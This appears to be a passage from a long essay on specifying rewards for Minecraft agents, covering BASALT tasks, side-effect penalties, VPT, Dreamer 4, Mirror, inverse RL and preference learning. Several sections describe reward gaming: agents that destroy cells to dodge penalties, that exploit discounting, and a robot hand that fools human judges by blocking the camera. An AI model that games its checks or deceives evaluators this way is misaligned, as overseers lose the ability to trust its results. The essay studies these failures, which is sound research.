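A good builder who levels seven blocks of ground for the handsome house scores $3.9 - 0.7 = 3.2$, while an agent that puts the shuffled cube in a field far outside the village scores 4. Yet the instructions to the people who recorded demonstrations for *BEDD* expressly allowed them to reshape the ground. The instructions forbade leading a cow out of its pen, but an agent that does so loses no points here because no blocks change.

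The designer can add terms for cows and villagers, but the agent could also wall up a neighbour's door or flood a field, and it's hard to see where the list would end. Nobody states most of these prohibitions, because a person asked to build a house would not consider doing such things.

The designer has to define when a task is "finished", which is difficult even for the cave task. If the program gives the reward at the end of the episode, then with discounting the agent does best to end the episode by throwing the snowball as soon as the checks pass, without giving the tour. If the program gives the reward at every step while the house stands, the agent should never throw the snowball.

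The *BEDD* recordings contain a real example of this last problem. A recording counts as successful if the player ended the episode by pressing a key. One cave recording that counted lasted less than two seconds, and the player had probably pressed the key by mistake. In 67 others, the player found a cave but kept exploring and never pressed the key.

### What the reward leaves out

The penalty for changing the village addressed a separate difficulty. Even if a program could recognise a perfect house, a reward for the house alone would place no value on the rest of the village. Suppose an agent can save 100 steps by taking stone from a neighbour's wall instead of walking to a quarry. At a discount factor of 0.999, a reward received 100 steps earlier is worth about 10 percent more, so the optimal policy is to take the stone from the wall.

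Researchers call such unintended changes side effects. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that every action has many effects and that it is impractical to list and penalise all the bad ones.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a test for this, a game on a grid in which each cell is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. The agent can move around and add or remove cells. It gets 3 points for each living cell it creates in a marked area, 1 point for each red cell it removes, and 1 point for reaching the exit.

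The grid also contains green patterns, which have no effect on the reward. Many are so fragile that one careless step can make them collapse. Wainwright and Eckersley measure the damage by comparing the green cells with what would have been there if the agent had done nothing. They could easily have added a penalty for touching green cells, but they left it out because they want to find agents that avoid damage nobody thought to list.

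They also tried a simple general penalty for every cell, of any colour, that differed from its starting state. Some levels contained spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. The table gives performance and damage as percentages of the maximum possible, except that performance on the last task is the share of levels completed.

| Task | Penalty per cell | Performance | Damage to green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
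|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 0 | 48% | 35% | – |
| | 1 | 42% | 21% | – |
| | 2 | 27% | 13% | – |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 76% | 27% | – |
| | 1 | 70% | 19% | – |
| | 2 | 53% | 10% | – |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 28% | 9% |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 91% |
| | 1.5 | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Walk to the exit | 0 | 64% | 62% | – |
| | 0.1 | 7% | 65% | – |

On levels without spawners, the penalty reduced the damage but also the agent's performance. With spawners, a small penalty made things worse. The yellow cells were not there at the start, so the agent could avoid losing points by destroying them. Random variation alone accounts for a disturbance of about 10 percent. On the walking task, even a slight penalty kept the agent from finding the exit and did not protect the green patterns.

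The penalty in the house example has the same flaw. Wheat in a village ripens by itself and villagers harvest it, so a comparison with the starting state penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause.

Turner and colleagues tried a subtler penalty on SafeLife. They gave the agent a second, essentially arbitrary reward function and penalised actions that changed how well it could do on that one:

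$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\bigl\lvert Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing) \bigr\rvert$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent could still get under the second reward after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Wrecking things tends to change what an agent can achieve whatever its goal, so a penalty based on one arbitrary goal may also protect the things people care about.

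This worked well on one building task with spawners, where the agent earned 111 percent of the reward of an agent without the penalty and caused only 39 percent of the side effects. Results on other tasks were mixed. On a removal task it avoided only a quarter of the side effects, and on a more crowded building task it caused 63 percent of them and earned less reward. The team also tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time, whereas Minecraft creates a new world for every episode. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels.

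When Turner and colleagues made the penalty strong enough, the agent stopped moving. Staying still would also be the safest way to protect a village, but the agent would never build a house. A general penalty also cannot distinguish changes the task allows, such as levelling the ground, from those it forbids, such as digging up a farm.

### Would enough checks do?

One could reply that the reward for the house had too few checks, and that designers can keep adding more as they watch the agent. The reward doesn't have to be perfect, either, as long as it makes building a decent house easier to learn than cheating. VPT's agent earned points for torches it hardly used and still found diamonds.

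A program with access to the game's data could probably compute a reward for some of the tasks. The judges who compared agents for *BEDD* answered several factual questions about the animal pen, such as whether it held at least two animals of the same kind, and the program could answer many of these. It could probably recognise a natural cave as well.

The judges' form also divides the house-building task into eight specific questions, but only one of them, about harm to the village, has a yes-or-no answer. For the others, judges decide which player did better on such things as location, style and looks. Each part of the task still needs a judgement, and so does the balance between the parts. One judge preferred a player who had managed to build a house, even though it was made of the wrong type of block. The designer of a reward function has to decide in advance how much finishing the house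 counts relative to using the right block.

The best case for checks is that, according to Fandom's Minecraft wiki, the game stores pieces of villages as files, with names such as "plains_small_house_5". A program could compare the new house with these files block by block, which would rule out the pillar, the dirt box and the shuffled cube. Further checks could require a door facing the path and no changes anywhere else.

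The best policy under this reward would build an exact copy of an existing house. But the people who recorded the demonstrations were told that they didn't need to copy a house exactly, and that slight deviations in the same style were more interesting. If the designer allows for this by requiring only a 90 percent match, an agent can build a copy with a tenth of the roof missing. A stricter check would also reject good houses.

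The waterfall task provides some indirect evidence. GoUp, a team in the 2022 competition, split each task into steps by hand and used image recognition to find the goal. Its agent created waterfalls at a rate closer to people's, but *BEDD* reports that it did poorly at choosing a location and taking the picture. An agent can therefore pass the obvious check, whether there is a waterfall, and still do badly at the rest of the task. This doesn't show what training on a list of checks would produce, because GoUp wrote rules for behaviour rather than a reward.

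Checks could thus specify the narrower task of copying a standard house on flat ground beside the path and touching nothing else. That may be all some designers need. For the original task, designers would discover a missing check only when somebody watched the agent and saw that the house was wrong, so the method still depends on human judgement.

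## How far can human demonstrations stand in for a reward?

Plenty of people can build the village house even though nobody can write a formula for it, so designers can record people doing the task and train an agent to act as they did. Researchers call such a recording a demonstration, whether or not it includes the keys the player pressed. Demonstrations can save work even when a game has a score. As *Pixels to Play* (2025) points out, reinforcement learning needs someone to instrument the game so that it yields a reward, which usually limits an agent to one game.

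### Predicting the next key press

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. For a recording of $T$ steps, the training procedure adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $o_1, \dots, o_t$ are the pictures on the screen up to step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the player took next. The step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01.

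The formula has no term for the player's goal. It gives the click that takes a finished pickaxe out of the crafting grid the same weight as a step to the left on the way to the trees. It also gives recordings of failed attempts the same weight as recordings of successful ones, unless someone removes the failures from the data.

### Labelling 70,000 hours of video

Cloning requires the player's actions, but videos on the internet show only the screen. Recording that much play with the keys included would have cost millions of dollars, by Baker and colleagues' estimate. In the VPT project, they recorded a small amount and used it to infer the rest:

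1. They hired players at $20 an hour and recorded their screens, key presses and mouse movements.
2. On 1,962 hours of these recordings, they trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that watches a stretch of video and infers which action the player took at each moment.
3. They searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. A classifier trained on 8,800 hand-labelled images removed sections with channel logos, pictures of the player's face or other game modes, which left about 70,000 hours.
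4. The inverse dynamics model labelled these videos with its best guesses.
5. They trained a policy on the labelled videos by behavioural cloning, which took nine days on 720 graphics processors. This policy is the VPT foundation model.

The second step needs little data because the inverse dynamics model uses the frames that follow an action to identify it. If those frames show the inventory opening, the player must have pressed the inventory key. A policy has to predict that key press before it happens, which requires inferring what the player wants. The inverse dynamics model identified 90.6 percent of key presses correctly on recordings it had not trained on. It was about a hundred times as data-efficient as cloning, and later tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been nearly enough.

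With cloning, designers specify a good part of the task by choosing the footage. In the third step, the team filtered the videos to keep only survival mode, in which players start with nothing and have to gather their materials. If the team had kept videos of players with unlimited blocks, the same loss function would have produced a different agent.

### What imitation achieved by itself

Without any reward, the foundation model learned to chop down trees, craft planks and occasionally make a crafting table. It also swam, hunted animals, ate, and took items from village chests. But it made far fewer tables than the hired players and got no further towards the diamond.

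Baker and colleagues then trained the foundation model further on two narrower sets of footage. The table compares how often the foundation model and the resulting agents obtained each item.

| Extra footage | Logs | Planks | Crafting tables | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 hours of online video from the first five minutes of a game | 4.3 times | 6.1 times | 2.5 times | None |
| About 420 hours of hired players building a basic house | 7 times | 59 times | 213 times | Wooden tools, cobblestone, stone tools |

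The house recordings were much shorter but worked much better. They contained the players' real key presses, came from the same version of the game that the agent played, and showed every player doing the same task. The team did not test how much each difference mattered.

The foundation model made 0.19 tables an hour, so 213 times as many would be about 40 an hour, far more than the 5.44 the hired players made in ordinary play. Either the agent made tables far more often than it needed to, or the figure of 213 was calculated from a different baseline.

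These numbers also don't show that the agent learned to build houses. OpenAI reports only that it sometimes attempted "rudimentary shelter construction". Many of the recorded players spent their first two minutes making tools. The agent evidently learned this opening better than the building that followed, probably because the opening was much the same in every recording while the houses differed. So the recordings of house-building mainly helped the agent make progress towards the diamond.

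In another experiment, Baker and colleagues tried to instruct the agent in words, using about 17,000 hours of captioned video to teach the policy how players' words related to their actions. The sentence "I'm going to collect seeds" made the agent collect more seeds, and similar sentences worked for wood and dirt. "I'm going to make a house" had no convincing effect. When the agent had materials for a stone pickaxe and was told to make a wooden one, it often made the stone pickaxe anyway, as most players would have.

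The cloning loss was not a reliable measure of skill either. Partway through training, the foundation model became worse at predicting the hired players' actions but did not play any worse. Of three model sizes, the smallest was the worst at predicting online players' actions but played best before any further training. Because the loss is also a proxy, designers who use it still need another way to tell whether an agent plays well. For this, Baker and colleagues mostly counted items.

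### Adding a reward to a cloned policy

Baker and colleagues next trained their cloned policies by reinforcement learning, using the hand-written rewards for items up to the diamond pickaxe. They added a KL penalty to keep the agents from forgetting skills they could not use yet, such as smelting iron.

The penalty is an extra term in the training loss:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \rho \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pt}}, \pi_\theta) = \rho \sum_a \pi_{\text{pt}}(a) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{pt}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}$$

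Here $\pi_{\text{pt}}$ is a frozen copy of the cloned policy, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over the actions available in the current situation.

Suppose the cloned policy opens a furnace with a probability of 1 percent. If training lowers this to 0.01 percent, the divergence is about 0.036. As the probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit, so the agent is penalized heavily for giving up the action altogether. If the two policies were swapped in the formula, the divergence in this example could never exceed about 0.01, however far the probability fell. The order Baker and colleagues chose is therefore well suited to preserving rare skills.

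They set $\rho$ to 0.2 at the start and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training. After about 4,000 rounds, it was

$$0.2 \times 0.9995^{4000} \approx 0.027$$

or 14 percent of its original value. While the penalty is strong, an agent that sees no difference in reward between its actions does roughly what a player would do. As the penalty weakens, the agent becomes freer to depart from the players' behaviour when that earns more.

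The team compared four ways of starting:

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Average reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost none | Occasional sticks |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | Yes | 25 | Diamond pickaxe |
| Early-game model | No | At most about 4 | Crafting table |

The agent in the last row learned to get only logs, planks, sticks and a crafting table, and its reward of 4 is the most that the reward function gives for those items. The early-game model could already get all four before reinforcement learning began. The agent's progress stalled after about 100,000 of the 1.4 million episodes in the main run.

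The last two rows are not perfectly comparable. At the usual learning rate, the agent without the penalty did not even learn to collect logs, so the team used a much lower rate for it, the best of five they tried. They also ran each experiment only once. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 4 and 25.

The agent cloned from house-building could already make stone tools, and in a preliminary test it earned more reward at first. But after 800,000 episodes the early-game model overtook it and showed signs of learning to smelt iron. Starting from the early-game model also avoided phantom crafting, according to Dharna and colleagues. An agent's skill after imitation therefore does not reliably predict how well it will learn from a reward.

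The best agent compared well with the hired players:

| Item within ten minutes | Agent | Hired players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The players had less reason to hurry than the agent did, because they had twenty minutes for the task and the table shows what they had after ten. Players who found a diamond completed the last step, making the pickaxe, about four times in five, while the agent did so only about one time in eight. Baker and colleagues do not explain this difference.

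The agent clearly did better than the players at obtaining an iron pickaxe. Cloning alone does not train an agent to do this, because its loss is lowest when the agent acts exactly as the recorded players did. But a randomly initialised agent trained on the reward alone learned almost nothing. The project needed both cloning and the reward to succeed on the diamond task, so demonstrations made the hand-written reward usable but did not replace it.

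### Errors that lead to more errors

A cloned policy learns from situations that human players reached, but it has to act in situations that its own actions lead to. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this mismatch covariate shift. After a small mistake, the agent may face a situation that no recorded player faced, where it is more likely to make another mistake, so its errors can compound.

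A simple calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step of an episode of $T$ steps. If it recovers at once, it makes $\epsilon T$ mistakes on average. In the worst case, it never recovers, and one mistake at step $t$ spoils the remaining $T - t$ steps. For small $\epsilon$, the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t) \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

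An agent that makes one mistake per 100,000 steps, and recovers from each, makes 0.12 mistakes on average in a ten-minute episode of 12,000 steps. If it never recovers, it loses about 700 steps per episode on average. Doubling the episode's length doubles the average number of mistakes in the first case but roughly quadruples the number of steps lost in the second.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no imitation algorithm, cloning or otherwise, can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case without further assumptions, even if it can query the expert for actions during training. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) finds the same pattern for discounted returns, where the worst-case loss grows with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At VPT's discount factor, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 1,000.

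Actual tasks are often easier than the worst case. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a range of difficulty and finds that commonly used benchmarks were at the easy end, where plain cloning works well. Minecraft probably has both easy and hard situations. An agent that misses a tree can turn back and try again, as many players do in the recordings, but one that has trapped itself underwater may have few examples to follow.

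Tests suggest that drift is a real problem on the BASALT tasks. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a VPT policy further on recordings of each task. The policy found a cave in 27 percent of attempts and failed every time at the waterfall, the animal pen and the house. They report that this agent and others trained on players' actions drifted away from familiar situations in tasks with several steps, such as the waterfall.

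One remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The agent plays, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reached, and the agent continues training with these examples added. The agent gets examples of how to recover from mistakes, but the expert has to keep supplying answers. Many experiments have found that DAgger and similar methods do better than plain cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) cautions that these experiments do not show that fewer accumulated errors cause the gain, since other differences between the methods might explain it.

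### Copying habits along with skills

The most common action in the hired players' recordings was to do nothing, which made up 35 percent of their actions. Players idled while they waited for something in the game to finish, paused to think or went to get a drink. Early in the VPT project, the cloned policies idled far more, often for more than 95 percent of their actions.

Baker and colleagues dealt with this by deleting idle frames from the training data. Deleting all of them helped, but deleting only runs of three or more worked slightly better. They found this out only after training their largest models. No simple rule can separate pauses that are part of the task from those that aren't, because the recorded action is the same whether a player is waiting beside a furnace or has gone for a drink.

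They don't say why the agents idled so much more than people. One possibility is the copycat problem, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies. A policy that receives recent frames can infer the player's last action and predict that the player will repeat it. At twenty actions a second, this prediction is nearly always right, so the loss is low. But an agent that follows it has trouble starting again once it has stopped.

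The way the software represented actions also contributed to the idling. At first, the policy chose each key independently. Baker and colleagues give an example in which half the players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. Each of the four keys is then pressed half the time. A policy that chooses them independently presses nothing one time in sixteen, which no player did, and produces one of the two real combinations only one time in eight. The team switched to choosing most keys jointly. In their comparison, the policy with independent keys still idled often after they had removed every idle frame from its training data.

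#### What the recording leaves out

The copycat problem is one form of a more general difficulty. A recording shows what was on the screen and what the player did, but not which part of the screen made the player do it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) calls the resulting error causal misidentification.

Suppose players in a set of recordings switch from a pickaxe to a sword when monsters approach, and monsters mostly appear in the dark. A policy can predict the switch well from either the monsters or the darkness. If it learns to rely on darkness, it will do well on the recordings, but in a dark, empty cave it will hold a sword when it should be mining. Relying on monsters gives a lower loss than relying on darkness only if the recordings contain enough moments in which the two cues predict different actions.

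*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposes first training policies that rely on different possible causes, then letting them act in the environment to find out which works. At the time, this approach had succeeded only in fairly simple synthetic tests. It also needs some way to judge which policy did well. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, implies this when it describes the second stage as a search among hypotheses through targeted interventions. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents* needs no access to the environment, but only because its designers already know that the misleading clue is the previous action.

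Demonstrations also leave a player's purpose ambiguous. A player building a house in a village may walk around a field of wheat to protect the crop, or just because the path ran that way. Someone who sees only the recording can't tell which. An agent that copies the detour will protect the crop in similar villages, but it has no reason to do so where the shortest route runs through the field.

### Agents trained from recordings since VPT

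Dreamer 4, the 2025 agent that learned the diamond task without playing the real game during training, shows how much a reward adds to training on the same recordings. Hafner and colleagues first trained a world model to predict what happens in the recordings, then trained the agent to copy the players' actions. They also trained a network to predict the rewards for the agent's 20 small tasks. The agent then practised inside the world model, using the rewards this network predicted.

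They tested versions of the agent with some of these parts missing:

| Training | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from scratch, without saying which task is next | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cloning from scratch, with the current task given | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Cloning on top of the world model, with the current task given | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

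Telling the cloned agent which task to do next made it about six times as likely to craft a stone pickaxe. The reward hardly changed how often it crafted a stone pickaxe, but it raised the rate for the iron pickaxe by more than two thirds, and only the agent with a reward found a diamond. The average time to make an iron pickaxe also fell, from 17.0 minutes to 13.3.

The training method uses only whether an outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much. Designers therefore don't have to decide how many points an iron pickaxe is worth relative to a log, which the three earlier projects each decided differently. They still have to write the list of tasks the agent follows in the test. The list has 25 instructions, starting with ten logs and twenty planks. It includes making a crafting table three times, so the agent can leave the old one behind when it goes underground.

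Dreamer 4 also has a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to its cloned policy, but with the two policies in the opposite order from VPT's. This order mainly penalises the agent for actions the cloned policy would almost never take. Hafner and colleagues chose it to keep the agent's behaviour reasonable. It also helps when the world model has errors, because strange actions are the most likely to exploit them.

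Hafner and colleagues state that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT, counting all 270,000 hours of video that Baker and colleagues found. VPT was trained on only the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so a fairer figure is about 28 times less. Even so, the simplest cloned agent in the table made a wooden pickaxe in about a third of its episodes, while VPT's early-game model made none in the same test. The simple agent learned from the hired players' real actions, used only passages in which a player completed one of the 20 tasks, and had sharper images and newer methods. Any of these might explain the difference, but well-chosen recordings may be more useful than a much larger number of miscellaneous ones.

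#### A video as the goal

Mirror, the agent that Ryu and colleagues presented in October 2026, has no reward function. A video planner takes in what the agent has seen and generates images of what a skilled player's screen would show next, and a second network works out which keys would turn the current image into the planned one. The planner is built on a 14-billion-parameter video model and was trained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft recordings. It makes each new plan from the agent's actual situation, which limits the build-up of errors.

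In one version, the second network learned from about 3,000 hours of recordings that included the players' key presses. This version of Mirror found a diamond in 5.5 percent of sixty-minute episodes (7 of 128), compared with 0.7 percent (7 of 1,000) for Dreamer 4. The difference is large, although each figure is based on only seven successes.

In the other version, the network had to learn from scratch what the keys do. It tried to follow the plan and learned from the result of each attempt, whether or not that result matched the plan. When the agent could not carry out a step, such as breaking its first block, the planner kept showing that step until a random variation in the agent's actions worked. After 140 hours of play, this agent made an iron pickaxe in 15.6 percent of episodes but never found a diamond. Dreamer's 2023 version, with milestone rewards and easier crafting, made an iron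 pickaxe in 1.7 percent of episodes after the same amount of play. But Dreamer had no recordings to learn from, while Mirror's planner was trained on thousands of hours of people playing.

Mirror still uses a hand-written sequence of subgoals to reach the diamond. The planner could not plan for a whole hour, so Ryu and colleagues wrote a program that checks the inventory, the player's health and whether a menu is open, then gives the planner a text prompt for the next subgoal. A milestone reward function checks the inventory in much the same way. Mirror uses the result to select an instruction and never as a reward in training, so the agent has no direct incentive to exploit the check.

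| Agent | Recordings | Reward | Who chose the steps | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 70,000 hours of online video, plus about 2,000 hours with key presses | Hand-written payment for each item | Designers, through the reward | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours with key presses | 0 or 1 for each of 20 tasks, predicted by a network | Designers, through 25 instructions | Diamond in 0.7% of sixty-minute episodes |
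| Mirror, with key presses | 2,946 hours of video, about 3,000 hours with key presses | None | Designers, through a program that picks prompts | Diamond in 5.5% of sixty-minute episodes |
| Mirror, without key presses | 2,946 hours of video | None | Designers, through a program that picks prompts | Iron pickaxe in 15.6% of sixty-minute episodes |

Other projects have applied cloning more broadly. *NitroGen* (2026) cloned players' actions from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. The resulting model learned new games with up to 52 percent more success than models trained from scratch. Ryu and colleagues also mention Pan-4B, a 2026 agent trained on 500,000 hours of internet video that still needed 2,000 hours of recordings with key presses. Agents can now also complete long tasks in Minecraft without recorded play. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) contrasts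 its agents with systems such as VPT and Dreamer, which learn their policies from large amounts of gameplay data or experience.

Mirror needed no list of subgoals for the fuzzy tasks. Ryu and colleagues trained its planner further on recordings of people doing each BASALT task, and the second network learned which keys to press through play. The agent found a cave in 82 percent of attempts and made an acceptable waterfall in 36 percent, compared with 95 and 100 percent for people. The agents' percentages are all consistent with eleven attempts per task, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, plain cloning had never produced a waterfall. Mirror failed every time on the animal pen and the village house, with or without recorded key presses. Only GoUp, which followed steps that people had programmed, succeeded at either.

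## Can the intended reward be inferred from what people say and do?

A recording of a player walking around a wheat field doesn't show whether she wanted to protect the crop, and behavioural cloning copies her actions without inferring her goal. If a program could infer that goal, an agent could pursue it in places where nobody had made a recording. Researchers have tried to infer rewards from demonstrations, choices between two video clips, reward functions that designers have already written, and the moves of a person the agent is helping. Each method needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and the accuracy of the inferred reward depends heavily on the accuracy of that model.

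### From demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which a person's recorded behaviour is close to the best possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the behaviour was optimal. People make mistakes, so many later methods assume Boltzmann rationality instead. Under this model, a person in state $s$ takes action $a$ with probability

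$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and then playing as well as possible, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random. The algorithm searches for a reward that makes the recorded actions probable.

Suppose players at the edge of the wheat field go around it nine times out of ten and otherwise walk straight through. With $\beta = 1$, odds of 9 to 1 mean that going around is worth $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ points more than walking through. We can infer only this difference from the recordings. Trampling the wheat might lose players 2.2 points, or staying on the path might earn them 2.2. If players also lose a point for the time the detour takes, the penalty for trampling might be 3.2.

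Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. Even a reward of zero everywhere makes any recorded behaviour optimal, because no action is better than any other. They suggested choosing a reward that separates the recorded behaviour as clearly as possible from the alternatives. This is a reasonable heuristic, but it doesn't guarantee finding what the player wanted.

Players' mistakes provide a little more information about the reward. If players always took the best action, the recordings would show only which action was best. Under the Boltzmann model, the rate of mistakes also shows how much better that action was, which rules out the zero reward here. The recordings still don't reveal potential-based bonuses, because these shift the value of every action in a given state by the same amount and leave the action probabilities unchanged.

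This ambiguity does no harm if the agent stays in the environment where the algorithm learned the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for the standard models of behaviour, but also show that the guarantee does not extend to new environments. In a village where the path runs through the wheat, an agent rewarded for staying on the path would follow it, while an agent penalised for trampling wheat would avoid it. This is a practical problem in Minecraft, which creates a new world for every episode.

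Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that demonstrations of the same goal in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, under one standard model of noisy behaviour. For example, a few recordings from villages with a path through the wheat would distinguish between the two explanations above.

Others reply that an agent may not need the true reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng give an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert when measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if the algorithm never recovers that reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For driving, the features might be speed and distance from other cars. For the village house, somebody would have to write a feature such as "matches the other houses", and nobody knows how to do that.

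#### When the model of the person is wrong

More recordings don't help if the algorithm assumes the wrong model of how people make decisions. Suppose a player gives up an immediate reward of 1 point to look for a diamond that takes 10,000 steps to find. Her choice implies that she values the diamond at more than 22,000 points if the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.999, but only at more than 2.7 points if it assumes 0.9999.

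Skalse and Abate find that this sensitivity is general. Even a small error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed effects of actions, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. They add that psychologists have found that people discount the future differently from the standard formula and are sensitive to risk, while the usual models treat them as risk-neutral.

Similar problems arise when the player lacks information. A player may walk past a diamond because a layer of stone hides it. An algorithm that reads the whole map and assumes she can see it too would infer that she doesn't care about diamonds.

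An algorithm could learn people's habits and biases from the same recordings as their goals. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that this always allows degenerate solutions if the algorithm selects the simplest overall explanation. For example, in the Boltzmann formula for a single choice, reversing the sign of both $\beta$ and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A player who wants diamonds and usually chooses well therefore looks the same as one who hates diamonds and usually chooses badly. Ruling out the second player requires an assumption that the data can't supply, such as that people are usually competent at getting what they want.

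That assumption seems safe enough for mining diamonds. The cruder models can also be improved. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which more realistic models of people reduced the error in the inferred reward, but they doubt that anyone will ever remove all such errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### From choices between two clips

A person who can't build a beautiful waterfall may still be able to say which of two waterfalls is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such judgements to train a reward function. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent and chose the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network $\hat r$ learned to predict their choices while the agent trained on the network's rewards.

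The network's prediction that a person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp(S_1)}{\exp(S_1) + \exp(S_2)}, \qquad S_i = \sum_t \hat r(o_t^i, a_t^i)$$

where $S_i$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip $i$. This is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win.

Suppose an agent is learning to build the village house. In clip 1 it adds a block to a wall beside the path, and in clip 2 it digs up a neighbour's farm. The network is still poorly trained and gives the clips totals of 0.2 and 0.8. It therefore predicts a preference for clip 1 with probability

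$$\frac{e^{0.2}}{e^{0.2} + e^{0.8}} \approx 0.35$$

The person chooses clip 1, so the loss is $-\ln 0.35 \approx 1.04$. Training raises $S_1$ and lowers $S_2$, each in proportion to the error of $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$. If the two totals could be adjusted directly, a step size of 0.5 would change them to 0.52 and 0.48 and raise the predicted probability to 0.51. In practice, training changes the network's weights, so other clips of farms being dug up are likely to lose reward too, which is why a few hundred answers can guide an agent through hours of play.

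People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers were random, which changes the predicted probability to $0.9\hat P + 0.05$. The loss from a single answer is then at most $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$, so one careless choice can't distort the reward very much.

#### The first experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the real reward from the agent. They also removed early endings, such as when a robot falls over, because these reveal part of the goal. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Results were mixed on the Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and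 the agent did better than the same kind of learner trained on the game's score. In Qbert, the agent failed to finish the first level, possibly because the short clips were hard to understand.

They also taught the Hopper robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

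These experiments showed that people could specify a movement by recognising it. Judging a house takes longer, because players recorded for the BASALT tasks needed six and a half minutes on average to build one. Watching two complete attempts at normal speed would take thirteen minutes, and 700 such comparisons would take about 150 hours. Two-second clips are much quicker to compare, but the person would often have to guess whether a newly placed block would end up as part of a good house.

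Comparing short clips of equal length also can't show whether a typical step should earn slightly more or slightly less than zero, because adding the same amount to every step's reward raises both clips' totals equally and leaves the network's prediction unchanged. That doesn't matter when every episode has the same length, but in the BASALT tasks it can determine whether the agent throws its snowball too soon or never. Comparing whole attempts of different lengths would help.

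#### The hand in front of the camera

The method also relies on people being able to see what matters. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, by moving between it and the camera, learned from such judgements. Dharna and colleagues point out that the judges had only a single view, and that the agent could satisfy them without learning the fine movements needed for grasping.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent knew about a judge or a camera. It earned reward whenever the picture looked right, and covering the object was evidently easier to learn than picking it up. A Minecraft agent could similarly earn approval by building only the front wall of a house, if the clips always showed the house from the front.

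OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. The tour at the end of the BASALT house task similarly helps the judges by showing them all the walls and the roof. Such fixes work when somebody notices what the judges are missing.

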